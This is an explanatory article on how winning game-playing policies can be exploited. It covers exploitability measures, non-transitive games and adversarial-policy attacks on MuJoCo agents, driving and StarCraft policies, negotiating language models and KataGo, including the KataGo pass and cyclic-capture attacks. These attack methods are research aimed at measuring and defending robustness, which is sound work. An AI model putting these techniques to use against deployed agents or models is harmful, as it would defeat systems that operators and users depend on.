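# Exploitability of a dominant policy and the use of diverse populations in multi-agent reinforcement learning

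## What does it mean for a winning policy to be exploitable?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent takes actions, receives a numerical reward for their consequences, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Multi-agent reinforcement learning involves several agents, such as the two players in a game of Go or the cars at a junction. According to Ding's *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a single agent's environment does not respond strategically to the agent, whereas in a game each player's return depends on the policies that the others choose.

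A policy is exploitable if some opponent can win more against it than that opponent would if both sides played perfectly. An unbeaten record does not rule this out, because it covers only the opponents the policy has met. Ding observes that many game-playing systems have performed well against fixed programs or against human players in a small number of matches, but that it is unclear how their policies would fare against an opponent that models them and adapts.

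### Policies, best responses and equilibrium

A policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to an action or to probabilities over actions. In rock-paper-scissors, "always play rock" is a deterministic policy, meaning one that takes the same action whenever it observes the same thing. "Play each move with probability one third" is a stochastic policy, meaning one that randomises. The policies that researchers train for Go or StarCraft are large neural networks, but they are rules of the same kind.

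In a two-player zero-sum game, such as chess, Go or two-player poker, one player's gain is the other's loss. A best response is the policy that does best against a fixed opponent or mixture of opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to "always play rock" is "always play paper".

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no player gains by changing only its own policy. Two players who each randomise evenly among rock, paper and scissors are in equilibrium: whatever either of them switches to, it still wins a third of the time, loses a third and draws a third. In zero-sum games the equilibrium also carries a guarantee, which comes from John von Neumann's minimax theorem. Write u(π, σ) for the average payoff of policy π against policy σ. Then

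max over π of min over σ of u(π, σ) = min over σ of max over π of u(π, σ) = v

The left-hand side is the highest payoff the first player can secure when the opponent replies as damagingly as possible. The middle expression is the lowest payoff the second player can hold the first to. By the theorem, both equal v, the value of the game. An equilibrium policy earns at least v on average against every opponent, however well the opponent knows the policy. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) therefore treats an equilibrium policy as the standard of optimal play.

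Self-play trains an agent against itself or an earlier copy of itself. A noughts and crosses program might start with random moves, play thousands of games against its own copy, keep the changes that win more often, and continue against the improved version. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) describes the procedure as a loop that takes the current agent, searches for one that beats it, and repeats with the new agent. The loop needs no human examples or outside opponent, but it rests on the assumption that an agent which beats its predecessor also beats all the earlier agents.

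### Exploitability and NashConv

The definition of exploitability is simplest in a symmetric game, where both players have the same options and face the same payoffs. Neither seat has an advantage, so the value of the game is zero. The exploitability of a policy π is then the largest average payoff that any opponent can obtain against it:

E(π) = max over σ of u(σ, π)

The exploitability of π is never negative, because an opponent can always copy π and break even. It is zero exactly when π is an equilibrium policy. If a win counts +1, a loss counts −1 and there are no draws, an opponent that wins 90 per cent of its games against π gains 0.8 per game on average, so the exploitability of π is at least 0.8.

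In chess and Go one side moves first, so the two seats differ. One remedy is to have the players meet twice and swap sides, as Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, do. The other is to measure both seats. Take a pair of policies, π₁ for the first player and π₂ for the second, with u₁ and u₂ as the two players' payoffs. Work out how much each player would gain by switching to a best response while the other stays put, and add the two gains. The sum is known as NashConv:

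NashConv(π₁, π₂) = [max over σ of u₁(σ, π₂) − u₁(π₁, π₂)] + [max over σ of u₂(π₁, σ) − u₂(π₁, π₂)]

In a zero-sum game the two subtracted terms cancel, so NashConv is the sum of the two best-response payoffs. This is convenient because NashConv can then be calculated without knowing the value of the game, which Timbers and colleagues point out is in general as hard to find as a solution. Half of NashConv is the average gain per seat, which Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues (2019) call exploitability in *OpenSpiel*, a description of a widely used software library for games. Their formula also covers games whose payoffs add up to a nonzero constant k, such as chess with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. In those games, k is subtracted from the sum of the two best-response payoffs before halving.

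Papers differ on whether to halve the sum. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (Lanier, Monette et al., 2026) uses the average, while *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (Perez Nieves, Yang et al., 2021) calls the undivided sum exploitability. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) defines a separate exploitability for each player's policy, relative to the value of the game. All of these measures reach zero at the same point, perfect play, but the same pair of policies can have an exploitability of 0.4 in one paper and 0.8 in another. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021), which set out to reproduce published results, had to put them on a single scale before comparing them.

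### A champion that loses to a bad player

Suppose a pool holds ten policies for rock-paper-scissors, with a win worth +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Nine favour scissors, playing rock, paper and scissors with probabilities (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). The tenth, the champion, favours rock and plays (0.6, 0.2, 0.2).

The champion beats each of the other nine policies in the pool. It wins with probability 0.44, which is the sum of the chances that its rock meets scissors (0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36), its paper meets rock (0.04) and its scissors meet paper (0.04). It loses with probability 0.28, the sum of the chances that its rock meets paper (0.12), its paper meets scissors (0.12) and its scissors meet rock (0.04). It therefore gains an average of 0.16 a game.

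An outsider now plays against the champion. Pure rock beats the champion's scissors and loses to the champion's paper equally often, so it averages 0. Pure scissors beats paper 0.2 of the time and loses to rock 0.6 of the time, so it averages −0.4. Pure paper beats rock 0.6 of the time and loses to scissors 0.2 of the time, so it averages +0.4. An opponent that mixes the three moves earns a weighted average of these numbers, so it cannot do better than +0.4, and the champion's exploitability is therefore 0.4.

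Paper itself does badly in this pool. Against the nine policies that favor scissors, it wins 20% of its games and loses 60%, for an average score of −0.4.

| Policy | Gain against the champion | Gain against the other nine | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Champion (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 0 | +0.16 | 0.4 |
| The nine (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | −0.16 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Pure paper | +0.4 | −0.4 | 1 |
| Pure rock | 0 | +0.4 | 1 |
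| Even randomisation | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The champion is no harder to exploit than the policies it beats, but a league table of average results does not reveal this, even if pure paper joins the pool. The champion then averages 0.104 a game over its ten opponents and stays on top, each of the nine original opponents averages 0.024, and paper, the one policy that exposes the champion's weakness, finishes last with −0.32. Paper is also far more exploitable than the champion, since scissors beats it every time. A best response is defined only by how well it does against one opponent, so it can do badly against others.

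Randomising evenly is the only policy in the table that no opponent can exploit, but it wins nothing from the pool. Being safe against the worst opponent and winning against the usual ones are separate goals, and no policy in the table achieves both.

In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) assembled a pool close to this one, made up of 43 programs from competitions that Darse Billings ran in the early 2000s. Each match lasted 1,000 rounds. One program plays exactly the mix of the nine, 20 per cent rock, 20 per cent paper and 60 per cent scissors. The best response to it is to play rock in every round, which should win about 400 points a match. Against the whole population, however, always playing rock lost an average of 610 points a match, close to the worst result of any program (−648), and its most damaging opponent beat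 it in all 1,000 rounds. Greenberg, the winner of the second competition, predicts its opponent's moves from the history of play. It averaged +288 and lost no more than about 4 points a match to any program in the population. So a policy that adapts to its opponent can do well on both goals, at least against the opponents in this collection.

Timbers and colleagues found a gap between beating a policy and fully exploiting it in Leduc poker, a card game small enough for a computer to find exact best responses. They trained a policy with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and a near-equilibrium policy won 0.72 per game against it. The trained policy's NashConv was 4.78, or 2.39 per seat, so a best response would have won more than three times as much. Random play has a NashConv of 4.74 in the same game, so by this measure the trained policy was slightly more exploitable than a random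 one.

### Dominant policies and dominant strategies

The champion is a dominant policy in that it beats every other policy in the current pool. The game theory term "dominant strategy" is much stronger. It means a strategy that does at least as well as every alternative, whatever the opponent does. The champion is not a dominant strategy, because paper does better than it against an opponent who plays rock.

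In a symmetric zero-sum game, a dominant strategy has zero exploitability. Against any opponent policy σ, it does at least as well as σ does against itself, and σ breaks even against itself. This argument doesn't apply to a dominant policy, which is dominant only relative to the policies in the pool, so adding a new policy can end its dominance.

Dominant strategies are rare in interesting games. Even when Lanctot and colleagues considered only the 43 programs in their collection, Greenberg dominated just five of them, scoring higher than each did against every opponent. Each of the other programs, though weaker, scored at least as well as Greenberg against some opponent.

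### Transitive and non-transitive games

In the example, the champion beats the nine, the nine beat paper, and paper beats the champion. A game with a cycle like this is non-transitive.

In a transitive game, the champion of a pool can lose only to a better player. Balduzzi and colleagues define such a game by a rating f, a single number for each policy, such that the payoff of π against σ is f(π) − f(σ). The Elo system in chess makes a looser assumption of the same type, that a player's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two ratings. Where that holds, an outsider that beats the champion has a higher rating and so beats everyone else in the pool too. In a purely cyclic game, the opposite extreme, every policy's wins against some opponents exactly offset its losses against others. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every symmetric zero-sum game between parametrised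 agents, such as neural networks, is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part, and few games have only one of the two.

This limits what match results can establish. An observer who has seen only rock and paper, and not scissors, would conclude that paper is the better move. Balduzzi and colleagues make the general point that a policy that looks inferior may belong to a cycle the observer has only partly seen, and that no finite pool of policies can rule this out without further assumptions about the game.

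Board games also have cycles. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. In their argument, two strategies use their early moves to signal which strategy each of them is, while either side can still win. They then play towards a result fixed in advance for that pairing. These results can follow any pattern of wins and losses, including a cycle, and the pattern can cover more strategies if the players can exchange more information before the outcome is settled. Noughts and crosses allows 47 such strategies. In Go, moves on just half of the board can carry at least 1,000 bits, enough to distinguish 2^1000 strategies.

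These are contrived strategies that nobody would use to win, and Czarnecki and colleagues expect cycles to become rarer as play approaches perfection. The theorem shows that Go is not transitive, but it is little evidence about strong players. Actual play is better evidence. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) counted rock-paper-scissors cycles in games from two online chess servers, and the cycles followed the pattern that Czarnecki and colleagues had predicted.

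### Perfect and hidden information

A game with cycles can still have an unexploitable policy. In rock-paper-scissors, every pure move loses to another, but no opponent can expect to beat a player who chooses each move at random with equal probability. The form of an unexploitable policy depends largely on what the players can see.

A game has perfect information if each player, when it moves, knows everything that has happened so far, as in Go and chess. If such a game also has no element of chance and must end after a finite number of moves, then either one side can force a win or both can force at least a draw. This theorem is named after Ernst Zermelo, who proved it for chess in 1913. Working backwards from the end of the game shows why it holds. Each finished position has a known result. A position one move from the end is assigned the best result that the player to move can reach. The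 same rule assigns a result to positions two moves from the end, then three, and so on back to the opening position. A policy that always moves to the position with the best result is deterministic, and an opponent gains nothing by knowing it in advance, because the assigned results already account for the opponent's most damaging replies.

Go, under rules that forbid endless repetition, therefore has a deterministic policy that nobody can exploit. Timbers and colleagues estimate that the game has roughly 10^170 decision points, so nobody can write that policy down. Go programs learn approximations instead, and errors in these can leave a losing line open, which is what the attacks on superhuman Go programs look for. If a program's policy is deterministic, an opponent who finds one such line can repeat the same moves and win every time. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess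 program with one obscure losing line and a program that always resigns are therefore both maximally exploitable. In these games, it matters how hard the losing line is to find, and approximate measures of exploitability can take account of that.

Poker is different because each player holds cards that the other cannot see. Rock-paper-scissors also has hidden information, though this is less obvious. The OpenSpiel paper shows this by turning it into a game in which the players take turns. The first player writes a choice on a piece of paper and lays it face down, the second does the same without knowing what the first chose, and then they turn the papers over.

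When a game has hidden information, a predictable policy reveals it to the opponent. If a poker player bets only on strong hands, the opponent can safely fold to every bet, so a sound policy must sometimes bluff, and at the right frequency. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020) shows how exact this frequency can be, using a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the stakes double whenever either player chooses scissors. The optimal policy is to play rock and paper 40 per cent of the time each and scissors 20 per cent. Against that mix, rock loses 0.4 to paper and wins 2 × 0.2 from scissors, so its expected payoff is zero, as it is for paper and scissors. If a player chose rock more often, an opponent could profit by playing paper. The value of a move therefore depends on how often the policy plays it, unlike in Go.

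Optimal play in games with hidden or simultaneous moves is usually randomised, but not always. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) describes rock-paper-scissors-water, where both players can play optimally by always choosing the fourth move, water. Even in this game, self-play can fail to settle on water if each new policy is a best response to the last.

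## How does an opponent learn to beat a policy that beats everyone else?

The weakness of the rock-paper-scissors champion is easy to work out because its policy is just three probabilities. A policy that controls a simulated footballer or a car is a neural network, and nobody can calculate the best response to it by hand. An attacker can instead search for one with reinforcement learning, by training a new policy only against the champion and rewarding it for winning. The new policy is called an adversarial policy, and the champion is called its victim.

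### Freezing the victim

Learning against an opponent that is also learning is difficult because a tactic that works early in training may stop working later. The attacker avoids this by holding the victim's policy fixed. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Adversarial Policies* that this turns the two-player game into a single-player problem.

Suppose that in state s the attacker takes action a and the victim takes action b. The rules of the game, or the physics of the simulator, lead to the next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a, b). A frozen victim chooses b in state s with a probability v(b | s) that never changes. As Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022), in *Imitating Opponent to Win*, write it out, the chance of reaching s′ after the attacker's action a is an average over the victim's possible actions:

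P_v(s′ | s, a) = sum over b of v(b | s) × P(s′ | s, a, b)

The victim's action no longer appears on the left-hand side of the equation. Its fixed policy is now part of the environment, so standard single-agent algorithms apply.

An attacker can learn to beat the frozen rock-paper-scissors champion by playing each move a few hundred times and keeping the one with the best average result, which is paper. The attacker does not need to know the champion's probabilities. The same principle applies in games with long sequences of moves, but the attacker needs far more trials.

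A perfect solution to the single-player problem would be a best response to the victim. Training usually stops short of that, so the adversary's results give a lower bound on exploitability. If an adversary wins 86 per cent of its games, a best response would win at least that often. A victim that withstands one attack might still lose to a better attacker.

### What the attacker needs

The opponent mainly needs to play a great many games against an unchanging copy of the victim. In the black-box attack by Gleave and colleagues, the attacker could play unlimited games and observe the victim's actions, but had no access to the network's weights or internal activity. Some attackers have more access, such as those that beat superhuman Go programs, which also queried the victim's network.

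An attacker can beat the victim without tampering with its inputs. Earlier attacks on reinforcement learning added small changes to the images a policy received, as researchers do to fool image classifiers. Gleave and colleagues note that a driver cannot add noise to chosen pixels in another car's camera images or make a building disappear from them. The driver can change those images only by driving. An adversarial policy is similarly limited to legal moves.

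Gleave and colleagues argue that it is realistic to assume a frozen victim, because developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then freeze it so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. Ma, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *SUB-PLAY*, give the example of a manufacturer that sells drones or legged robots with one fixed policy and updates it every few months. An attacker who learns to beat one unit can then beat every customer's. A victim that changes its policy can escape the attack. Bui and colleagues give the example of an adversary trained against "always rock", which will learn to play paper and will lose every game if the victim switches to scissors.

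### Four simulated sports

Gleave and colleagues tested the attack on policies that Bansal and colleagues had released in 2018. The policies control jointed bodies in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Each policy receives the positions and velocities of its own joints, the contact forces on them, and the positions of its opponent's joints. Bansal and colleagues had trained the policies by self-play against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents, for 680 million to 1,360 million timesteps.

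There were four games:

- Kick and Defend, a penalty shoot-out between two humanoids.
- You Shall Not Pass, in which a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it.
- Sumo Humans, in which a humanoid wins by staying on its feet after its opponent has fallen.
- Sumo Ants, the same contest between four-legged bodies.

The attackers trained for 20 million timesteps, less than 3 per cent as many as the victims. They learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. The only reward came at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. Training one attacker took about eight hours on four processor cores.

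In You Shall Not Pass, the best adversary won 86 per cent of its games, compared with 47 per cent for the ordinary blocker from Bansal and colleagues' collection. It lay on the ground in a contorted position, never standing up, while the runner fell over without being touched. The adversaries in Kick and Defend never stood up either, and they also outperformed the ordinary opponents against the typical victim.

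In Sumo Humans, a player who falls down loses at once, so the adversary learned to kneel in a stable position at the centre of the ring. One of the three victims fell over in 88 per cent of games while trying to tackle it. The adversary won 62 and 45 per cent of games against the other two, fewer than the best ordinary opponents won.

### Why lying down works

An unfamiliar opponent might beat these victims only because they had never encountered anything like it. To check, Gleave and colleagues tested the victims against two other unfamiliar opponents, one that moved at random and one that went limp. In Kick and Defend, these opponents won between 30 and 50 per cent of games, so unfamiliarity may explain part of the result there. In You Shall Not Pass and the sumo games, they won less than 1 per cent of the time.

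In a second test, the researchers hid the adversary from the victim by replacing the opponent's position in the runner's input with a fixed, typical starting position. They changed nothing else. The table gives the share of You Shall Not Pass games each blocker won.

| Blocker | Against the normal runner | Against the runner that cannot see it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

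When the runner could not see its opponent, it did much worse against the ordinary blocker but almost always beat the adversary. Nearly all of the adversary's advantage therefore came from what the runner observed, not from physical obstruction. Having more information made these networks do worse, which would never happen to an ideal reasoner.

The reversal is also evidence that the game is not transitive, because the blocker determines which of the two runners does better. Gleave and colleagues conclude that researchers should be careful with training methods that assume transitivity, such as self-play, even in sports where professionals reliably beat amateurs.

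The researchers also recorded the activity of 128 units in a victim's network over 20,000 timesteps of play against an ordinary opponent, and fitted a statistical model to it. They then used the model to calculate how probable the victim's activity was against other opponents. The activity was least probable against the adversary, but only slightly more probable against an opponent that moved randomly. Random movement hardly ever wins in three of the four games, so unusual activity alone is not enough to make a victim fail.

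The attack did poorly in Sumo Ants. Gleave and colleagues had predicted this because they hypothesized that a victim is more vulnerable when the adversary controls more of the numbers the victim observes. The adversary's joint positions make up 24 of those numbers in Sumo Humans and 15 in Sumo Ants. But the comparison covers only two bodies, which differ in more than their number of joints. The experiments also do not distinguish this hypothesis from Bui and colleagues' explanation, which is that an ant can often get a draw by jumping to the ground without touching its opponent, making it hard for any attacker to win.

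### Fine-tuning against one adversary

An obvious defence is to train the victim against the policy that beats it. Gleave and colleagues tried this in the game You Shall Not Pass, where the victim is a runner trying to get past a blocker. The adversary's win rate fell to around 10 per cent, but the runner could no longer play well against the ordinary blocker. When they trained the runner against both opponents, it resisted the adversary just as well and kept more of its skill, though the ordinary blocker won 57 per cent of games, about ten points more than before the retraining.

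The researchers then froze the fine-tuned runners and repeated the attack. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first had. They also beat the original runner, which they had never trained against.

The defence did change how the attack worked. The first adversary made the runner fall without touching it, whereas the new ones lay on the ground and tripped it. Gleave and colleagues took this as a sign that the runner had become harder to confuse, and suggested that training it against a growing pool of adversaries might protect it more broadly.

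Bui and colleagues proved a bound that helps explain why small repairs may not be enough. If the old and new victims' action probabilities differ by at most ε in every state, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are), the payoff of the best response changes by at most C√ε. A victim that changes only slightly therefore stays almost as exploitable as before. But with the discount factor of 0.99 that Gleave and colleagues used, C is more than 11,000 times the largest reward difference in a single step, so the bound is too loose to be informative about a fine-tuned network in practice.

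### Predicting the victim's next move

In the basic attack, the adversary learns about the victim only through wins and losses. Bui and colleagues added an imitator, a second network trained to copy the victim's recorded play. At each step the imitator predicts the victim's next action, and the adversary receives this prediction as an extra input. The two networks train together because the victim's behaviour depends on what the adversary does. In the stronger version, the imitator also learns to play well against the adversary, which makes up for the shortage of recorded games early in training.

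They tested this on the same four games. The table gives win rates against the original victims, with wins and draws together in brackets.

| Game | Ordinary opponent | Basic attack | Attack with imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 28% (29%) | 48% (49%) | 89% (90%) |
| You Shall Not Pass | 38% (38%) | 56% (56%) | 67% (67%) |
| Sumo Humans | 7% (7%) | 22% (61%) | 72% (87%) |
| Sumo Ants | 39% (56%) | 10% (41%) | 3% (80%) |

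The imitator helped most in Kick and Defend and Sumo Humans. In Sumo Ants, the adversary learned to avoid losing but gave up almost all its wins. In You Shall Not Pass, the basic attack won 56 per cent of games here, whereas Gleave and colleagues reported 86 per cent for the best of five training runs. Results from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even when the method and the victims are nominally the same.

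The imitator study also gives more evidence that resistance to one adversary does not carry over to another. Bui and colleagues retrained the victims on a mixture of an ordinary opponent and an adversary. In Kick and Defend, a victim retrained against the basic attack won 31 per cent of its games against the imitator-based adversary, compared with 91 per cent for a victim retrained against that adversary.

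Language models can now write such an imitation as a program. In *RevengeBench*, Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to reconstruct 75 hidden policies from their play in five games, including a simplified battle simulator and poker. The policies were programs of up to about 450 lines. A model could watch a policy play and write opponents to draw out revealing behaviour. For example, an opponent that keeps to a fixed order of safe moves shows how the target breaks ties. The reconstructions closed 34 to 72 per cent of the gap in behaviour between a simple starting program and the target.

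Five models then wrote counter-policies for 20 of the targets. Each model won more often with the reconstruction than with only the rules of the game, and most often with the target's true source code. The models that were weakest without help gained most. Stronger targets were not noticeably harder to reconstruct, but all the targets were among the better players in the collection and had similar ratings. None of the targets adapted or concealed its strategy, which would make the task harder.

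### Attackers who see only part of the game

The attackers in the MuJoCo games could see everything that mattered. Ma and colleagues studied attackers with a limited view. In one game, the attacker controlled fast prey chased by a team of slower predators, which were the victims of the attack. The attacker might fail to see predators at random or because they were out of range. In a second game, a forest hid any player inside it.

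The SUB-PLAY method splits the problem by how many predators the prey can see. With three predators there are four cases, from none visible to all three, and the attacker trains a separate policy for each. Some cases come up rarely and provide little experience, so the method copies experience from neighbouring cases. During a game, each prey switches to the policy for the number of predators it currently sees.

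On average, SUB-PLAY cut the predators' performance to between 52 and 59 per cent of its normal level, depending on the kind of limitation. Training SUB-PLAY's prey took 2.4 per cent as long as training the predators. The normal level was measured against simple prey, which move at a fixed speed and change direction only after collisions, so part of the drop could reflect better prey. Other comparisons make that unlikely to be the whole explanation. With two prey, three predators and a quarter of sightings missing, the predators caught the simple prey in 90 per cent of games, prey trained by self-play in 92 per cent, prey from the basic attack in 78 per cent and prey from SUB-PLAY in 58 per cent. Against predators that followed hand-written rules, the SUB-PLAY prey did slightly worse than the simple prey, because they had learned to escape the particular predators they were trained against.

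The attack worked even when the prey could not see the predators. The prey fled to the edge of the map at full speed, which requires little information about the predators. A fixed routine like this can be enough to exploit a fixed policy.

Five rounds of retraining did not stop the attack, and fine-tuning helped only a little. Ma and colleagues also let the defender choose among several policies, which made almost no difference if the attacker had trained against all of them. When the attacker had trained against only a third of them, the attack was usually less effective, by 43 per cent in one setting, but in a few settings it became stronger.

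### Attacks on driving policies

Driving is not a zero-sum game, because two drivers both want to avoid a crash. An adversary that tries to cause one may succeed against even the best possible driver, so a collision shows a fault in the victim only if a competent driver could have avoided it. Gleave and colleagues kept to zero-sum games for this reason.

In *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving*, Sharif and Marijan (2021) trained an adversarial car in CARLA, an urban driving simulator. Two victim cars had learned over 610 episodes to cross a T-junction using camera images. Sharif and Marijan trained the adversary against one of them for 101 episodes, then tested it against both. They tried two rewards, one mainly for collisions and one for leaving the road.

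The adversary that learned to leave the road did more damage. Without an adversary, the two victims never collided with other cars and were off course for 9 and 28 per cent of an average episode. With this adversary, their collision figures rose to 55 and 40 per cent, and their time off course rose to 91 and 97 per cent. Retraining against it lowered the collision figures to 8 and 7 per cent, but retraining against the collision-seeking adversary made collisions with cars more frequent for both victims.

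These victims are weaker than the MuJoCo policies. They had never trained with an adversary, and one of them often left its lane on its own. Ding trained a PPO exploiter against frozen policies and likewise found that a policy from single-player training was easier to exploit than almost all those from two-player methods. Sharif and Marijan also tested the retrained cars only against the adversaries used in retraining, so their results do not show whether a new adversary would succeed, as one did in You Shall Not Pass.

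Later work tries to keep the attacks fair. In *Dynasto* (2026), training encourages an adversarial vehicle to approach the car under test dangerously and to produce interactions that meet formal conditions for a valid failure. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) keeps the attacker close to ordinary traffic. If J(y) is the return that the driving policy earns when the other vehicle follows path y, the ideal attacker chooses y with probability proportional to

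(probability of y in ordinary traffic) × exp(−J(y)/τ)

A path is therefore likely if real drivers might take it and the victim handles it badly. A small temperature τ concentrates on the worst cases, while a large one stays near normal driving. Because J covers progress and lane-keeping as well as safety, the attacker can find failures other than crashes. The attacker also keeps learning as the driver improves, since a driver trained against a fixed attacker can learn to avoid one type of collision but remain vulnerable to others.

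An attacker may not need to take part in the victim's task. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Peng, Zheng and colleagues trained bystanders that belonged to neither side. The bystanders could not observe the victims' rewards, so they learned from visible signs of failure, such as damage and delay. In small StarCraft II battles, they cut the victims' win rates from at least 95 per cent to at most 10 per cent. The victims' success rate fell from 100 to 12 per cent in a highway simulation and from 72 to 28 per cent at a simulated junction.

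Retraining made the policy worse at ordinary play here too. One round raised a StarCraft team's win rate under attack from 0 to 80 per cent but lowered its win rate without an attack from 95 to 35 per cent. PATROL, a defence that trains the victim towards equilibrium, held the win rate at 82 per cent in a one-against-one battle. When Peng and colleagues changed the number of attackers and retrained them, the win rate dropped to 38 per cent.

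### Language models as victims

The same procedure works on language models that negotiate. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) built games in which two players exchange messages and divide items they value differently. Both can do well by cooperating, but each can gain in the short run by demanding too much. Agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning became greedy and learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model run at a low reasoning setting, which kept making concessions to a partner that made none.

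Exploitation means something different here, because the greedy player's gain need not equal the other's loss, and two greedy players both end up worse off than two cooperative ones. Piche and colleagues also used a different protection, training another agent with a method that accounts for how its actions affect the other player's learning. It cooperated with cooperative partners and punished greedy ones. When they froze this agent and trained a new opponent against it, the opponent moved towards cooperation and did not learn to exploit the agent.

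## Can superhuman Go programs be beaten this way, and has any defence held?

The simulated runners and wrestlers in the MuJoCo experiments were clumsy by human standards, so they may have been vulnerable because they lacked skill. Go is a harder test for the attack because the best programs play far better than any human and an attacker can only place stones or pass. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, and won 97 per cent of games against it at a superhuman setting.

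### KataGo and its search

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A group that loses its last liberty is removed from the board. A group is "dead" if its owner cannot save it, even if it is still on the board. Two passes in a row end the game, and the player who controls more of the board wins.

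KataGo, which David Wu published in 2019, combines a neural network with a search. The network's policy head gives a probability for each possible move, and its value head estimates the chance of winning from a position. Before each move, the program builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. The number of visits per move measures how much it searches. Each new visit starts at the current position and walks down the tree. At KataGo's own turns, the walk follows the move c with the highest score:

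V(c) + α × p(c) × √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c))

Here V(c) is the average value estimate of the positions explored after c, p(c) is the policy head's probability for c, n(c) is the number of positions explored after c, N is the number explored from the point of choice, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far, and the second favours promising moves that the search has explored little. At the opponent's turns, the search applies the same rule from the opponent's side using the same network, so in effect it treats the opponent as another KataGo.

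That is reasonable in self-play, which is how KataGo learns. Its policy head learns to imitate the result of the search, and its value head learns to predict the winner. The network that Wang and colleagues attacked had trained for the equivalent of at least 15,881 days on one V100, a data-centre graphics processor. They estimated that it plays like a weak professional when it doesn't search, and better than any human when it searches with more than about 128 visits a move.

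### The attack

The attacker had gray-box access to KataGo, meaning it could feed any position to the network and read the output but could not inspect the weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has at least this much access.

Wang and colleagues gave the adversary a small network of the same type as KataGo's, but needing only about one forty-eighth as much computation to evaluate a position. The adversary started from random weights, played against a frozen KataGo, and trained only on its own moves so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

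The attack also changes the adversary's search, because an adversary that treated its opponent as a copy of itself would plan for the wrong replies. At KataGo's turns, the search draws a move from KataGo's policy head. This underestimates KataGo's strength when KataGo itself searches. A more exact version runs KataGo's full search at each of these turns, but it multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits. The policy-head version was good enough for most of the results, with 600 visits per move for the adversary. More visits did not help.

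An adversary that starts as a random network loses every game against a superhuman opponent and so gets little useful feedback. The researchers solved this with a curriculum of increasingly strong opponents. KataGo's developers had published networks from its whole training history. The adversary began against a weak early network and moved to a stronger one whenever it won more than half its games. Once it could beat the latest network playing without search, the researchers raised KataGo's search budget in steps, up to 131,072 visits a move.

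### The pass attack

The first adversary took 20.4 V100 days to train, 0.13 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo, and won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search. It secured one corner and left scattered stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo was far stronger. Human players would agree that those stones were dead and remove them before counting. These games used rules written for computers, which score the board largely as it stands and count an empty area that touches both colours for neither player. KataGo therefore needed to capture the stray stones before passing. It passed without doing so, the adversary passed too, and the game ended with the adversary ahead.

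In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. After its last move, its value head always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 per cent. On average, the network predicted a win by about 135 points, but KataGo lost by 86 points one move later.

Wang and colleagues reject some observers' objection that KataGo had merely played as a polite human would. They reply that they had switched off its optional features for human-style play, and that it lost under rules it had trained on. But the attack stopped working once KataGo searched 32 positions a move, and a hand-written rule against early passing defeated it in all 1,000 test games. The rule also created a new weakness, because it stopped KataGo from passing in some positions where whoever moves first loses stones and both sides should pass. Another adversary learned to set up such positions.

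### The cyclic attack

The researchers then repeated the attack on the patched program. The new adversary found something much more serious, which also worked without the patch.

The adversary starts by playing badly. In one game that the team's Go expert analysed, KataGo's estimated chance of winning passed 90 per cent before move 10. At move 20 the adversary began a small square of stones that looked dead. KataGo surrounded it, and the surrounding stones joined into a closed ring. Over more than a hundred moves, the adversary surrounded the ring from the outside. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that someone who had played for a few months might find. It played elsewhere and lost the ring and the game. In a typical game, KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays above 99 per cent until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

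| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

More search helps KataGo but is not a practical defence, because ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. An expert picked ten positions from games KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits, each its last chance to win, and with 500,000 visits KataGo found a winning move in eight of them. But adversaries that train against deeper search set traps that take more moves to complete. The capture came an average of 6.4 moves after the last chance to win in games against a low-search KataGo, and 8.4 moves after it in games against a high-search one. In five positions from games lost at a million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

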